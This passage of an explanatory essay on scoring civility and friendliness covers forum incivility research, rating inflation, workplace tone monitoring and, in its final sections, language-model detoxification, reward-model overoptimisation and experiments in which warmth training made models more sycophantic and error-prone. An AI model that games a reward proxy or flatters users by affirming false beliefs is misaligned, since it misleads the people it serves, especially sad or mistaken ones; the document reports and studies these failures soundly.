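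Rossini makes a broader version of this argument. People with power have used standards of civility to decide which kinds of speech are acceptable, for example by describing protest movements as uncivil and so discrediting the minorities behind them. Rossini therefore recommends taking calls for more civility online "with a grain of salt". The argument draws on accounts of protests and social movements, so it doesn't establish how often people on forums complain about tone to dodge a question. No study seems to have measured that. Such a study would need to follow threads past the complaint to see whether the question was ever answered.

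### How much hostility comes without rudeness

Researchers have measured how often hostile content appears in a polite tone, which is a closely related question. In the comparison below, "rude" describes tone and "intolerant" describes attacks on people's rights or equal standing, which Papacharissi calls "uncivil".

In *A Closer Look at Multidimensional Online Political Incivility*, Pendzel, Lotan and colleagues (2024) trained software on 13,000 labelled tweets and used it to classify 2.6 million political tweets by Americans. For *Beyond Hate*, three people labelled 2,030 memes, which are pictures with short text.

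| Study | Material | Rude only | Intolerant only | Both | Share of intolerant items that weren't rude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papacharissi | 268 newsgroup messages | 16% | 8% | 6% | 55% |
| Rossini | 12,330 news comments | 34% | 4% | 4% | 48% |
| Pendzel and colleagues | 2.6 million tweets | 15% | 11% | 2.5% | 81% |
| *Beyond Hate* | 2,030 memes | 13% | 6% | 31% | 16% |

The last column is the share of intolerant content that even a perfect detector of rudeness would miss. It varies too much to give a general figure. Researchers assembled the memes to test hate detection, so they may be cruder than what people usually post. The share among the tweets may be high because Pendzel and colleagues defined intolerance broadly. They counted attacks on a whole political party, including the complaint that "you Republicans don't even know how to keep the electricity on!", which many people would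 consider ordinary partisan grumbling.

A perfect rudeness filter would also remove a lot of tolerant speech. Most rude items were not intolerant in Papacharissi's sample, in Rossini's (89%) or among the tweets (86%). The memes were the only sample in which most rude items (about 70%) also attacked a group.

None of these studies shows people switching from rude to polite intolerance, because none compares a forum before and after it began to police tone. An increase in polite intolerance after such a change would be evidence of switching. Researchers would have to measure that increase in absolute numbers, because polite intolerance could become a larger share of the total simply because moderators had removed the rude kind.

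Papacharissi noticed that people who had been rude in the heat of an argument often apologised afterwards, while those who had attacked a group's rights never did. In one thread, someone posted a manifesto for white supremacy that contained no rude words. One reader answered politely and another angrily. A filter for rude language would have let the manifesto through and blocked the angry reply.

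Pendzel and colleagues looked at which words their software associated with each category. Rude tweets contained insults and swear words, which are negative almost anywhere. Intolerant tweets contained words such as "democrats", "catholics" and "left", which also appear in harmless political talk. No word list can separate intolerant uses of these words from harmless ones, which helps explain why Perspective and similar tools miss so much implied hate.

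### The case for policing tone anyway

Defenders of civility rules have good evidence that rudeness harms people. Wikipedia editors, especially newcomers, became less active after receiving toxic comments. Papacharissi cites Mitra's study of a newsgroup about India, where angry and insulting exchanges often deterred people from joining in. Even Rossini, who thinks incivility can be a legitimate part of political argument, cites findings that it mobilises people who enjoy heated debate and demobilises those who avoid conflict. Tolerating rudeness therefore also affects who takes part in a forum, and the people it drives away may never speak up there.

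Substitution is also unlikely to be complete. An insult takes seconds, while a polite campaign against someone takes patience and some skill. If a rule leaves only the second option, many hostile people will probably not bother. The model of the Weirside member doesn't include this effect, because that member has no wish to hurt anyone. For people who do, a penalty on insults makes hostility harder overall, so the total can fall even if the polite kind grows. Nobody has measured the net effect on a real forum.

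Defenders also argue that content is harder to judge than tone, but the studies that compared the two give conflicting results. The two experts in *Beyond Hate* agreed about equally well on both, with a kappa of 0.77 for tone and 0.78 for content. The third labeller, a trained non-expert, agreed with them much less on both. Crowd workers who labelled tweets for Pendzel and colleagues agreed more with each other on rudeness (0.63) than on intolerance (0.54), but their majority verdicts matched those of a political communication scholar slightly better on intolerance (0.61) than on rudeness (0.57).

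Results from software are also mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 labelled 81% of the memes correctly for intolerance and 74% for rudeness. On the tweets, the older GPT-4 did better on rudeness, with an F1 of 0.66 compared with 0.48 for intolerance. The difference may come from the models, the material or the definitions. Given a written definition of intolerance, people and software can apply it about as consistently as they apply one for rudeness, at least for some kinds of material.

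Choosing the definition is more contentious. *Beyond Hate* compares its labels with the memes' original labels, which followed a definition of hate that covered race, religion, sex and similar characteristics but not politics. The original labels marked over 90% of the racist memes as hateful, but only 35% of those that denied the legitimacy of political opponents or called for their elimination. A forum can defend either counting political hostility as hate or leaving it out, but some members will accuse it of taking sides whichever it chooses. The strongest argument for rules about tone is that people who disagree about politics can still agree not to call each other idiots. But such rules aren't neutral in practice if the software that enforces them flags some dialects more than others.

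Wikipedia's problem is harder, because an editor can slant an article without being intolerant. To recognise the slant, someone has to know the subject and what the best sources say. It is therefore reasonable for the arbitrators to refuse to rule on content, since a mistaken ruling by non-experts could entrench an error.

Ordinary moderation may be enough to curb intolerance, though. Rossini compared comments on the same political stories on Brazilian news sites and on Facebook. The news sites moderated their comments, but the largest publisher in the study had no tools to do so systematically on Facebook. After allowing for the topic and other features of the discussion, comments on Facebook were about 43% more likely to be intolerant, while rudeness didn't differ significantly between the two platforms. Moderation isn't the only possible explanation, since the two platforms may attract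 different commenters. But we would expect this pattern if the news sites' moderators removed attacks on groups and left most of the swearing alone.

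## When people are rated or paid for friendliness

Outside forums, people's income can depend on how pleasant customers, employers or machines rate them. This gives people a stronger reason to feign friendliness, and it gives human raters a reason to be generous.

### How perfect ratings became normal

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studies an online labour market where employers hire people for remote tasks such as programming and data entry. When a contract ends, the employer rates the worker from 1 to 5 stars on six qualities. Communication and cooperation, the two closest to friendliness, make up 30% of the total. The rest covers skills, quality of work, availability and keeping to the schedule. The rating is only partly a tone score, but a rating for friendliness alone would put the same social pressure on the employer.

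The share of contracts that received five stars rose from 33% at the start of the data to 85% at the end. The paper gives the period as six years, although its charts run from 2007 to 2016. The average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85, and almost half of that rise came in 2007.

Fear of direct retaliation can't explain employers' generous ratings. Workers also rate employers, but the platform reveals both ratings at the same time, so neither side can give a bad rating in response to one.

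Ratings may have risen because the work got better, for example if the platform improved its matching or weaker workers left. Filippas and colleagues checked whether a change in who used the platform could explain the rise. They found much the same trend among first-time employers, new workers and pairs who had worked together before, and in jobs worth under $100 as well as jobs worth over $1,000. A change in the mix of users or jobs is therefore an unlikely explanation. A general improvement in the work is still possible, because it would have raised ratings in all these groups too.

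### Separating inflation from improvement

To distinguish better work from softer standards, the researchers needed a second measure of employers' satisfaction that was under less pressure to rise. They used the comments that employers write alongside their star ratings. The comments are also public, but the platform doesn't average them, and a worker can complain about a missing star more easily than about a lukewarm comment.

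1. They trained software on 1,492 early reviews to predict the number of stars from the words. The software learned how many stars a comment of a given warmth earned at that time.
2. They applied it to later comments, which gave an estimate of the stars those comments would have earned under the old standards.
3. They compared the estimate with the actual stars. The actual average had risen from 3.96 to 4.86, but the comments justified a rise only to 4.25.

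Warmer comments therefore account for 0.29 of the 0.90-star increase, and the other 0.61 is inflation. The paper gives inflation's share as at least 67.7%, because written praise may have inflated too.

A simpler comparison doesn't depend on the software. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. Ratings accompanied by common praise, such as "good job", also rose. A change in the meaning of the words, rather than the stars, could explain both results only if harsh words had become milder while praise became stronger, but praise usually weakens with use.

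The platform also tried asking employers for a private rating, which it promised not to show to workers or other employers. About 15% said they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again for a similar project, while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public during the same period. Of the employers who would definitely not rehire the worker, 28.4% gave four or more stars in public. Some of those ratings may be honest, since an employer can find a job adequate and still want someone better next time. Almost no employers praised a worker in private but not in public.

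In June 2014 the platform changed the private question to ask employers how likely they were to recommend the worker, on a scale from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months the average private score fell while the average public score rose slightly. Both scores came from the same employers rating the same contracts, so growing satisfaction can't explain the rise in public scores during those months.

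### Why a bad rating becomes harder to give

Giving a bad rating can be unpleasant for an employer, who may feel guilty about damaging someone's income or expect complaints. This explains why ratings are too high, but not why they keep rising. According to Filippas and colleagues, they keep rising because the harm a rating does to a worker depends on the ratings other workers receive.

A worker rated four and a half stars was in the majority when a third of contracts earned five stars, but falls in the bottom 15% once 85% do. A slightly disappointed employer who doesn't want to seriously harm the worker then has to give five stars. That makes four and a half rarer still and gives the next employer even more reason to avoid it.

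The researchers also built a mathematical model in which both work and ratings are either good or bad. As an illustration, suppose half the workers are strong and do a good job 90% of the time, while the other half do a good job 50% of the time, so 70% of all jobs go well. Suppose also that a good job is worth 1, and that future employers pay what they expect a worker to deliver given the latest rating.

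1. If every employer is honest, a worker with a good rating has a 64% chance of being strong, and one with a bad rating has a 17% chance. They earn 0.76 and 0.57, so a bad rating costs the worker 0.19.
2. A disappointed employer gets a benefit of 0.05 from being honest, but feels some fraction of the worker's loss as their own. This fraction differs between employers and is spread evenly between 0 and 1.
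3. An employer lies when their share of the worker's loss outweighs the benefit of honesty. The market settles where about a third of disappointed employers tell the truth.

At that point, 90% of ratings are good, but only 70% of the work is. A good rating raises the chance that a worker is strong from 50% to just 54%. A bad rating is as informative as before, because nobody in the model gives one dishonestly.

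The model shows how considerate raters can make praise almost worthless, but it doesn't reproduce the growing cost of a bad rating. As lying becomes more common, the worker's loss from a bad rating shrinks from 0.19 to 0.15, because a good rating no longer earns much extra pay. The upward spiral needs a scale with several steps, on which four stars can turn from praise into criticism.

### What happened when the private ratings came out

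In March 2015 the platform began publishing each worker's average private rating. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so that workers couldn't normally tell who had given which score. Its designers hoped that employers would stay candid if nobody could trace a bad rating to them.

The private ratings began to rise at once, while the warmth of the written comments hardly changed. Filippas and colleagues measured the gap between the private rating and the rating predicted from the comments. In their preferred analysis, which compares each employer's ratings before and after the change, the gap widened by 0.07 points immediately and by another 0.011 points a month. After a year that would come to about 0.2 points on the ten-point scale, a small effect that was still growing.

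Since the batches hid who had given a bad rating, fear of retaliation is a poor explanation. Employers probably didn't want to hurt workers' prospects once the score mattered. Filippas and colleagues also mention that workers may have told employers how much the private score now counted, or offered to fix a bad job in return for a better score. The platform made the change for everyone at once, so the researchers had no control group and relied on the comments instead.

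Ratings also rose over time in the four other marketplaces the researchers had data on, including a home-sharing site and another labour market. Without a second measure, those increases could reflect inflation, improvement or both. The researchers expect inflation to be worst where the rating is personal, and note that scores for products on Amazon and restaurants on Yelp are more spread out. If they are right, ratings of a person's manner should be especially prone to inflation. Weirside's members, for example, would find it awkward to give two stars for civility to a neighbour they meet at the school gate.

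### Counting "please" at the drive-through

An employer can avoid lenient raters by using software to monitor what employees say. In February 2026 Burger King was testing headsets with an AI assistant called Patty in 500 American restaurants (Durbin, 2026, *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*). Patty is mostly used for tasks unrelated to tone, such as telling staff how to make menu items and alerting managers when the drink machine is running low. But it can also detect when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share this with managers.

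Burger King replied that Patty was a coaching tool and that "it's not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts". It called the words one of many signals that help managers understand service. heise online's *Burger King* adds that the friendliness figure is calculated for a branch. The company's digital chief, Thibault Roux, said the data are anonymous and managers receive totals for coaching. The company hasn't disclosed how it calculates the figure, but it hopes to include the tone of conversations as well as the words.

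Scoring branches instead of individuals weakens the incentive to fake friendliness. In a team of ten, one person's extra thanks raise the team's score by only a tenth as much as they would raise a personal score. But a manager who wants a better score can still ask the whole team to thank people more often.

The branch figure also has the weaknesses of any word count. A simple count would score "Please pull forward" and "Could you please say that again?" the same, although the 2013 politeness ratings were much lower for requests like the first. It would also miss an employee noticing that a customer is struggling with the menu and slowing down for them.

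Burger King doesn't seem to have published any results on whether Patty improves service. Its customer surveys could provide an independent check. Customer Experience Dive reported that satisfaction with lunch and dinner had risen by 4 points in the year to mid-2025, which executives attributed to investment in friendliness, food quality, accuracy and speed. Patty can't have caused that rise, because it came before the reported test.

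Later surveys will be hard to interpret too, because the chain has made other changes that could also make customers happier. In July 2026 it introduced an employee role for welcoming customers and correcting mistakes, according to MediaPost's *Burger King Launches Whopper Guarantee, Guest-Focused 'Champion' Role* (2026). By September it was also expanding hospitality training, as Hindustan Times' *America's Fast-Food Chains Are Making a Big Pivot—Back to Humans* (2026) reported. The company could isolate Patty's effect by comparing customer satisfaction in the test restaurants and in similar restaurants without the headsets. If the word count rose and satisfaction didn't, that would be good evidence that the count had stopped measuring hospitality.

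### When a score can cost someone the job

Burger King denies that it scores individuals, but other fast-food monitoring systems do. QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026) summarises an investigation into tools that track employees' friendliness, sales efforts and speed. Some score and rank individual employees, and the results can influence scheduling, discipline and job security.

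The most detailed example in *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers' Every Move* (Waite, 2026) is about driving. Waite interviewed Corrin Kearney, who delivers pizzas for a Domino's in Texas. An app scores each trip from 0 to 100 on acceleration, braking, cornering and speed, and the store displays the results on a leaderboard. According to Kearney, drivers who fall below 85 receive written warnings and eventually lose access to the Domino's system. Braking suddenly to avoid a collision can lower the score, so a driver may have to choose between a safe decision and a good safety score.

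This is one worker's account, and neither Domino's nor the app's maker answered Waite's questions. One prediction is that a similar friendliness score might penalise an employee who interrupts a cheerful script to warn a customer about an allergen.

Mayu Tobin-Miyaji, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is quoted in *Fast Company* calling friendliness scoring "sort of pseudoscience" and warning that it could penalise people for their accents or disabilities. The warning is plausible because speech software that mishears an accent will miss some of that employee's thanks, much as toxicity software has misjudged some dialects. Burger King could test for this by having people count the words in a sample of recordings.

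There is more evidence on workplace monitoring in general. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* describes a 2022 meta-analysis, led by the management researcher Daniel Ravid, of studies covering more than 23,000 people. The analysis found no correlation between the level of monitoring and performance, but monitored workers tended to report more stress. People who understood how the monitoring worked and what it was for felt more fairly treated and more satisfied with their jobs than those who didn't.

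In a 2025 review of the research, the psychologist Cornelius König suggests that workers improve briefly and then return to their routines. Some also get around the measure, for example by tapping a keyboard now and then while reading a book. In a 2020 study, electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed their daily driving limits but more likely to crash. This looks like the shift from unmeasured to measured tasks that the multitask model predicts, though the article doesn't give a cause for the crashes.

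Monitoring sometimes helps. In a 2024 study of remote workers, the productivity of top performers fell by nearly 20% after their employers let them switch off the monitoring software without explaining why. Productivity didn't fall when employers presented the same freedom as a reward for impressive work, so how managers explain a measure may matter as much as the measure itself.

### Showing friendliness and feeling it

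The sociologist Arlie Hochschild introduced the term "emotional labour" in *The Managed Heart* (1983), which draws on research with flight attendants. The term means managing one's feelings, or their outward signs, as part of a paid job. A worker who puts on a smile without changing how they feel is surface acting, while one who tries to feel friendly, for example by imagining that a rude passenger is frightened of flying, is deep acting.

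The distinction between surface and deep acting matters for tone scores because both can produce the same "thank you". Hülsheger and Schewe (2011) combined three decades of research in *On the Costs and Benefits of Emotional Labor*. Surface acting was linked to lower job satisfaction and poorer well-being, including exhaustion. Its correlations with poor well-being were around 0.4 to 0.5, which is substantial for research of this kind. Deep acting was only weakly linked to poor well-being, and its correlation with customer satisfaction was 0.37. Much of this evidence is correlational, so exhaustion may also lead to surface acting.

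Customers seem to notice some of the difference between authentic and feigned friendliness. In *Are All Smiles Created Equal?* (2006), Hennig-Thurau and colleagues varied how much service employees smiled and how authentic their friendliness was. Authenticity affected customers' emotions, but the amount of smiling didn't. A system that counts smiles or courteous phrases would reward the amount of friendliness displayed, which mattered less than its authenticity.

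A bonus based on the word count rewards surface and deep acting equally, and surface acting is usually the quicker way to produce the next sentence. If workers respond by faking more, the score will rise while they become more exhausted and customers gain little. Some evidence supports each step, but the studies described here didn't test the whole sequence. An employer could also encourage deep acting, for instance by giving staff more time with each customer, and the word count might then rise for better reasons.

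Call centres have more data on tone, since software can analyse both words and voices. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies in text chats. Software rated customers' messages as more positive in tone once agents had the assistant, and fewer customers asked for a manager. The researchers calculated the tone scores from the transcripts, so agents had no reason to tailor their replies to the scores. The drop in requests for a manager makes it more likely that customers really were happier.

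That study measured customers' tone and didn't reward agents for their own tone. For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 American workers about software that infers employees' emotions. The workers saw it as a serious invasion of privacy, and their answers suggested that people might perform the expected emotions partly to keep their real ones private. Fifteen interviews can't show how common this would be, but if a worker does it, the software can record excellent scores while failing to detect what the worker feels.

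Since February 2025 the European Union has banned AI that infers employees' emotions from biometric data such as their voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban probably doesn't cover counting the word "please", but it might cover Burger King's plan to assess tone. According to heise online, an employer in Germany would need the consent of the works council, a body elected by the employees, even for the word count.

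### Civility scores for citizens and cities

A public authority can impose consequences for a low score that a forum or employer cannot, and can offer rewards that they cannot. In September 2020 the Chinese city of Suzhou announced a "civility code", a personal score in the app that residents used to show their COVID-19 health status. The initial version covered traffic behaviour and volunteering. The city proposed giving people with high scores advantages in work, study and leisure, and warning or penalising people with low scores. After an online outcry, officials described the code as a voluntary trial.

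The scheme met resistance almost immediately and appears to have stalled before it could produce useful evidence about behaviour. The resistance is the best-documented part of its history. The scheme's likely distortions can only be predicted. Residents could log volunteer hours without helping anyone much, and someone with a spotless traffic record could still be cruel to a neighbour.

Chinese cities have competed for a civility title since 2005, when the Communist Party first named its "National Civilised Cities". Assessors examine documents, survey residents and make unannounced visits. The criteria range from public services to clean streets and orderly traffic, so the assessment covers more than how people treat each other. Preparing for an inspection can bring lasting benefits, such as repaired pavements and safer crossings.

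Inspections can also lead local officials to stage good results. Chinese state media have criticised officials for coaching residents in survey answers and for temporarily closing markets or small shops. These reports document distortion in particular places, but they can't establish how common it is or whether residents began to treat each other differently. To find out, researchers could compare conditions a few months before an inspection, during it and a few months after.

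A city could also improve its standing for the title by clearing away street vendors, which conflicted with the goal of keeping people employed. In May 2020, when the pandemic had put many people out of work, the office that runs the competition announced that it would not count street stalls and mobile vendors against cities in that year's assessment.

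## Language models trained to sound civil

Training a language model on a friendliness score affects every conversation the model has afterwards, whereas an employee can ignore such a score on a busy evening. Language models learn to write by predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, and developers then train them further to shape their behaviour. Developers can use a tone score to filter the collection, to reward the model for some outputs over others, and to grade the finished model.

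### The same tool at both ends

Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training text and 61 that used it to evaluate language models. Researchers also trained other toxicity software using Perspective's scores as labels, then judged that software by how well it agreed with Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular because Perspective helped define toxicity, determined what models could learn about it and was used to evaluate the results.

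Using Perspective both to filter a model's training text and to score its output can reward Perspective's errors. In an invented example, two models write 1,000 comments each, and Perspective correctly flags ten toxic comments from each. The second model's comments also include 50 harmless ones about gay life, and Perspective wrongly flags ten of those. The first model rarely mentions gay life because its developer used Perspective to filter the training text. Its toxicity rate is 1%, compared with 2% for the second model. The first model therefore appears safer because its training filter made the same mistake as the test.

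Errors in the other direction also go unnoticed. If Perspective misses a politely worded attack on a minority, the attack stays in the training text. When the model later writes something similar, Perspective is likely to miss that too.

The grades also depended on the version of Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues report that rescoring with a later version changed the ranking of 37 models on a well-known toxicity benchmark. A model could therefore have moved up or down the ranking without its developer changing it.

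They infer the circle from many separate findings and haven't measured how much each turn of it adds to the bias. Researchers need some means other than Perspective to assess what filtering does. A team at DeepMind tried this in 2021.

### What detoxification cost in 2021

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned. They trained other versions without the documents that scored badly on Perspective. The strictest filter kept 22% of the documents. They also filtered the output by having the model write up to four continuations of a text and rejecting those that another toxicity classifier scored too high.

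The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

| Version | After a toxic opening | After a harmless opening |
|---|---|---|
| No added filter | 87% | 44% |
| Strictest training filter | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Both | 8% | 1% |

Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic, so the improvement was real. But after strong detoxification, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. For the model trained with the strictest filter, 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". As real toxicity becomes rarer, false alarms make up more of the score, and pushing it lower mostly removes harmless text.

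Filtering also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The model with the strictest filter predicted text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and 34% on the most toxic. Some of the increase on toxic documents is desirable, since a detoxified model should be less likely to produce insults.

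Filtering worsened predictions more for some groups than for others. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered versions were worse at predicting those about women. Among the ethnic groups tested, predictions worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans. They also worsened more for tweets in African-American English, which the unfiltered model already predicted less well, than for tweets in white-aligned English, the researchers' term for the comparison dialect.

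In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four detoxification methods on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so a higher number means worse predictions. One method multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities.

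Another detoxification method had an adjustable strength. With it switched off, perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on tweets in white-aligned English. At a strong setting it was almost 400 times as high. The two sets of tweets were versions of the same messages in different dialects, so subject matter can't explain the gap. Few people would want to use the model at the extreme setting that produced the 400-fold figure, but the gap grew with strength for every method whose perplexity was measured.

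Crowd workers also compared continuations written by the original and detoxified models. The detoxified models tended to change the subject when the opening was in African-American English. Someone who writes in that dialect would have to switch dialects to get a relevant answer.

Xu and colleagues blame the toxicity labels that detoxification methods rely on. Software trained on these labels learns to associate words for minority groups with toxicity, as it did with "gay" in Jigsaw's early tests. It also learns to associate African-American English with toxicity, because crowd workers unfamiliar with the dialect misjudge it. Detoxification then steers the language model away from both the dialect and the words for minority groups.

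But a model that predicts a dialect less well doesn't necessarily treat its speakers more rudely. When Welbl and colleagues gave their models openings in each dialect, the strictest filter cut human-rated toxicity from 0.11 to 0.02 for African-American English and from 0.10 to 0.04 for white-aligned English. Perspective scores were still higher after African-American English openings, but the raters saw no clear difference. With 100 samples per model and dialect pair, they could have missed a small one.

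### Filtering since then

These models are tiny and old by current standards. Later researchers have complicated the findings by asking whether toxic text should be removed at all and by comparing the filters.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that removing toxic text made a model less likely to write it but also worse at recognising it. This is awkward for a developer who wants one model to avoid insults and also help moderators find them.

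Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, deliberately added toxic text to training data. They trained models with one billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, which made up between 0 and 25% of the total. Without any intervention, models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic. But when the researchers shifted the models' internal activity away from toxicity during text generation, models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan text were less toxic than models trained on none.

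The researchers propose that a model trained on few toxic examples represents toxicity in a way that overlaps with unrelated ideas, so suppressing it damages other abilities, while more examples let the model separate it out. As evidence, they could detect toxicity more accurately from the internal activity of the model trained with 4chan text. The benefit reversed at the highest proportions of 4chan text, and they don't recommend 25%. Choosing the training text with the better toxicity score would have been a mistake here, since the worse-scoring collection led to the better-behaved model.

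A compromise is to rewrite toxic passages while keeping their content. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting substantially reduced toxicity in both the data and the models trained on it, and largely preserved the meaning.

Different filters affect different groups. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, ran seven filters on web pages that mentioned people listed in a public database. A widely used list of banned words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Perspective removed only 0.13% and 0.11%, respectively. One filter meant to select high-quality writing removed 33% of mentions of women and 45% of mentions of men. But the people in the database are mostly prominent, so these figures don't show how the filters affect ordinary people writing in dialect.

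Stranisci and Hardmeier also read 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers increasingly don't disclose their filters. Outsiders therefore can't easily check whether current models still have the side effects that Welbl and colleagues and Xu and colleagues measured.

### Rewarding what people prefer

Developers now shape tone mostly after the first round of training. In a common method, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose the friendlier answer, friendliness raises the score, as do other qualities they prefer.

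Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers optimise too hard for this reward. Asking people about every answer would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell.

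Their simplest method was best-of-n, in which a language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one. The true reward followed this formula:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of a standard measure of how much the selected answers differ from the model's usual ones. For best-of-n, that measure is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The number α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how quickly the benefit wears off.

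1. The true reward stops rising when the next small increase in d adds nothing, which happens when α − 2βd = 0.
2. The peak is therefore at d = α/(2β), where the true reward is α²/(4β).
3. At d = α/β, twice as far, the whole gain has gone.

Suppose Weirside's assistant writes several drafts of a reply and posts the one with the highest reward, calculated with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

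| Drafts compared | True reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.81 |
| 24 million | 0 |

Ten drafts bring most of the available benefit. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, followed a similar curve, R = d(α − β ln d). The curve peaks where ln d = α/β − 1. Larger reward models and more comparisons to train them on raised the true reward the language models could reach. Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons should also help. If developers do this k times at even intervals, and α and β stay the same, the formula predicts an extra true reward of βd ln k.

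Gao and colleagues link α to regressional Goodhart and β mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, if the reward model learned that longer answers are better, it may keep rewarding length after the extra words stop helping. The same could happen with thanks and reassurance. Gao and colleagues didn't expect adversarial Goodhart, because their models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately. They warned that the curves might not hold for more capable models.

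Later work suggests that the true reward does not always rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which it can also rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on how the proxy reward's errors relate to the answers that optimisation favours. For example, a proxy reward that is ten points too high for every answer still ranks them correctly, so selecting by it does no harm.

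*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that the peak, the best achievable gain, grew in line with the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. That square root rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. More comparisons keep helping, but a developer who already has many will need vastly more for a noticeable improvement.

Both scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments came from software. Developers who rely on human raters face a second gap between what the raters choose and what is good for the raters. If people prefer answers that flatter them, training with a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will still produce flattery.

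### Training models to be warm

The clearest experiment on friendliness itself is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), from the Oxford Internet Institute. The researchers took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's 3,667 replies to sound warmer without changing the facts. They told GPT-4o to use the style of someone's "closest and most supportive friend", according to the instructions printed in the 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*.

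The researchers trained GPT-4o and four open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters on the rewritten replies. They then compared each model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 4.9 percentage points on general knowledge and 8.6 on medicine, with the other two tasks in between.

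They also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| Sadness | 11.9 points |
| A false belief | 11.0 points |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

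These are averages over the five models and four tasks, from separate statistical analyses. The paper's summary gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is larger than the average for any task on plain questions. Even the smaller figures matter, because they are highest for people who are sad or mistaken, who may particularly need a correct answer.

Sycophancy is agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth. The models trained to sound warm were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

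Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test, so they hadn't lost their general abilities. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0. Instructing three of the models to be warm, without training them, also tended to cause errors, though fewer and less consistently.

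The most important control was to train three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. So training itself didn't cause the damage in these models. The cold replies were also more concise and direct, so the comparison can't show that emotional warmth alone made the difference.

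In principle, a model can be friendly without making errors, just as a good doctor can be kind and correct. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that people often soften the truth when they want to be kind, so models learn from text in which kindness and softened truth appear together. Training that strengthens one may then strengthen the other.

### Is warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the experiment lacked a neutral control. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source. One version used ChatGPT's original replies and another used warm rewrites. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two of the Oxford study's tests.

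| Model | Misconceptions: original / neutral / warm | General knowledge: original / neutral / warm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 74 / 65 / 65 | 66 / 64 / 60 |
| Qwen | 82 / 73 / 76 | 54 / 49 / 45 |
| DeepSeek | 73 / 70 / 71 | 49 / 35 / 44 |

Training on the original replies did about as much damage as training on the warm ones, and sometimes more. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause was a mismatch between long, chatty training conversations and short factual tests. When they trained on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, most of the damage disappeared, even with warm replies.

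This weakens the case against warmth, but the cold control's result still needs an explanation. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, and their models all had about eight billion parameters, whereas the cold control used two larger open models and GPT-4o. Heavy training may damage small models whatever the tone, while lighter training may damage larger ones mainly when the replies are warm. Nobody seems to have compared the neutral, warm and cold versions on the same large model.

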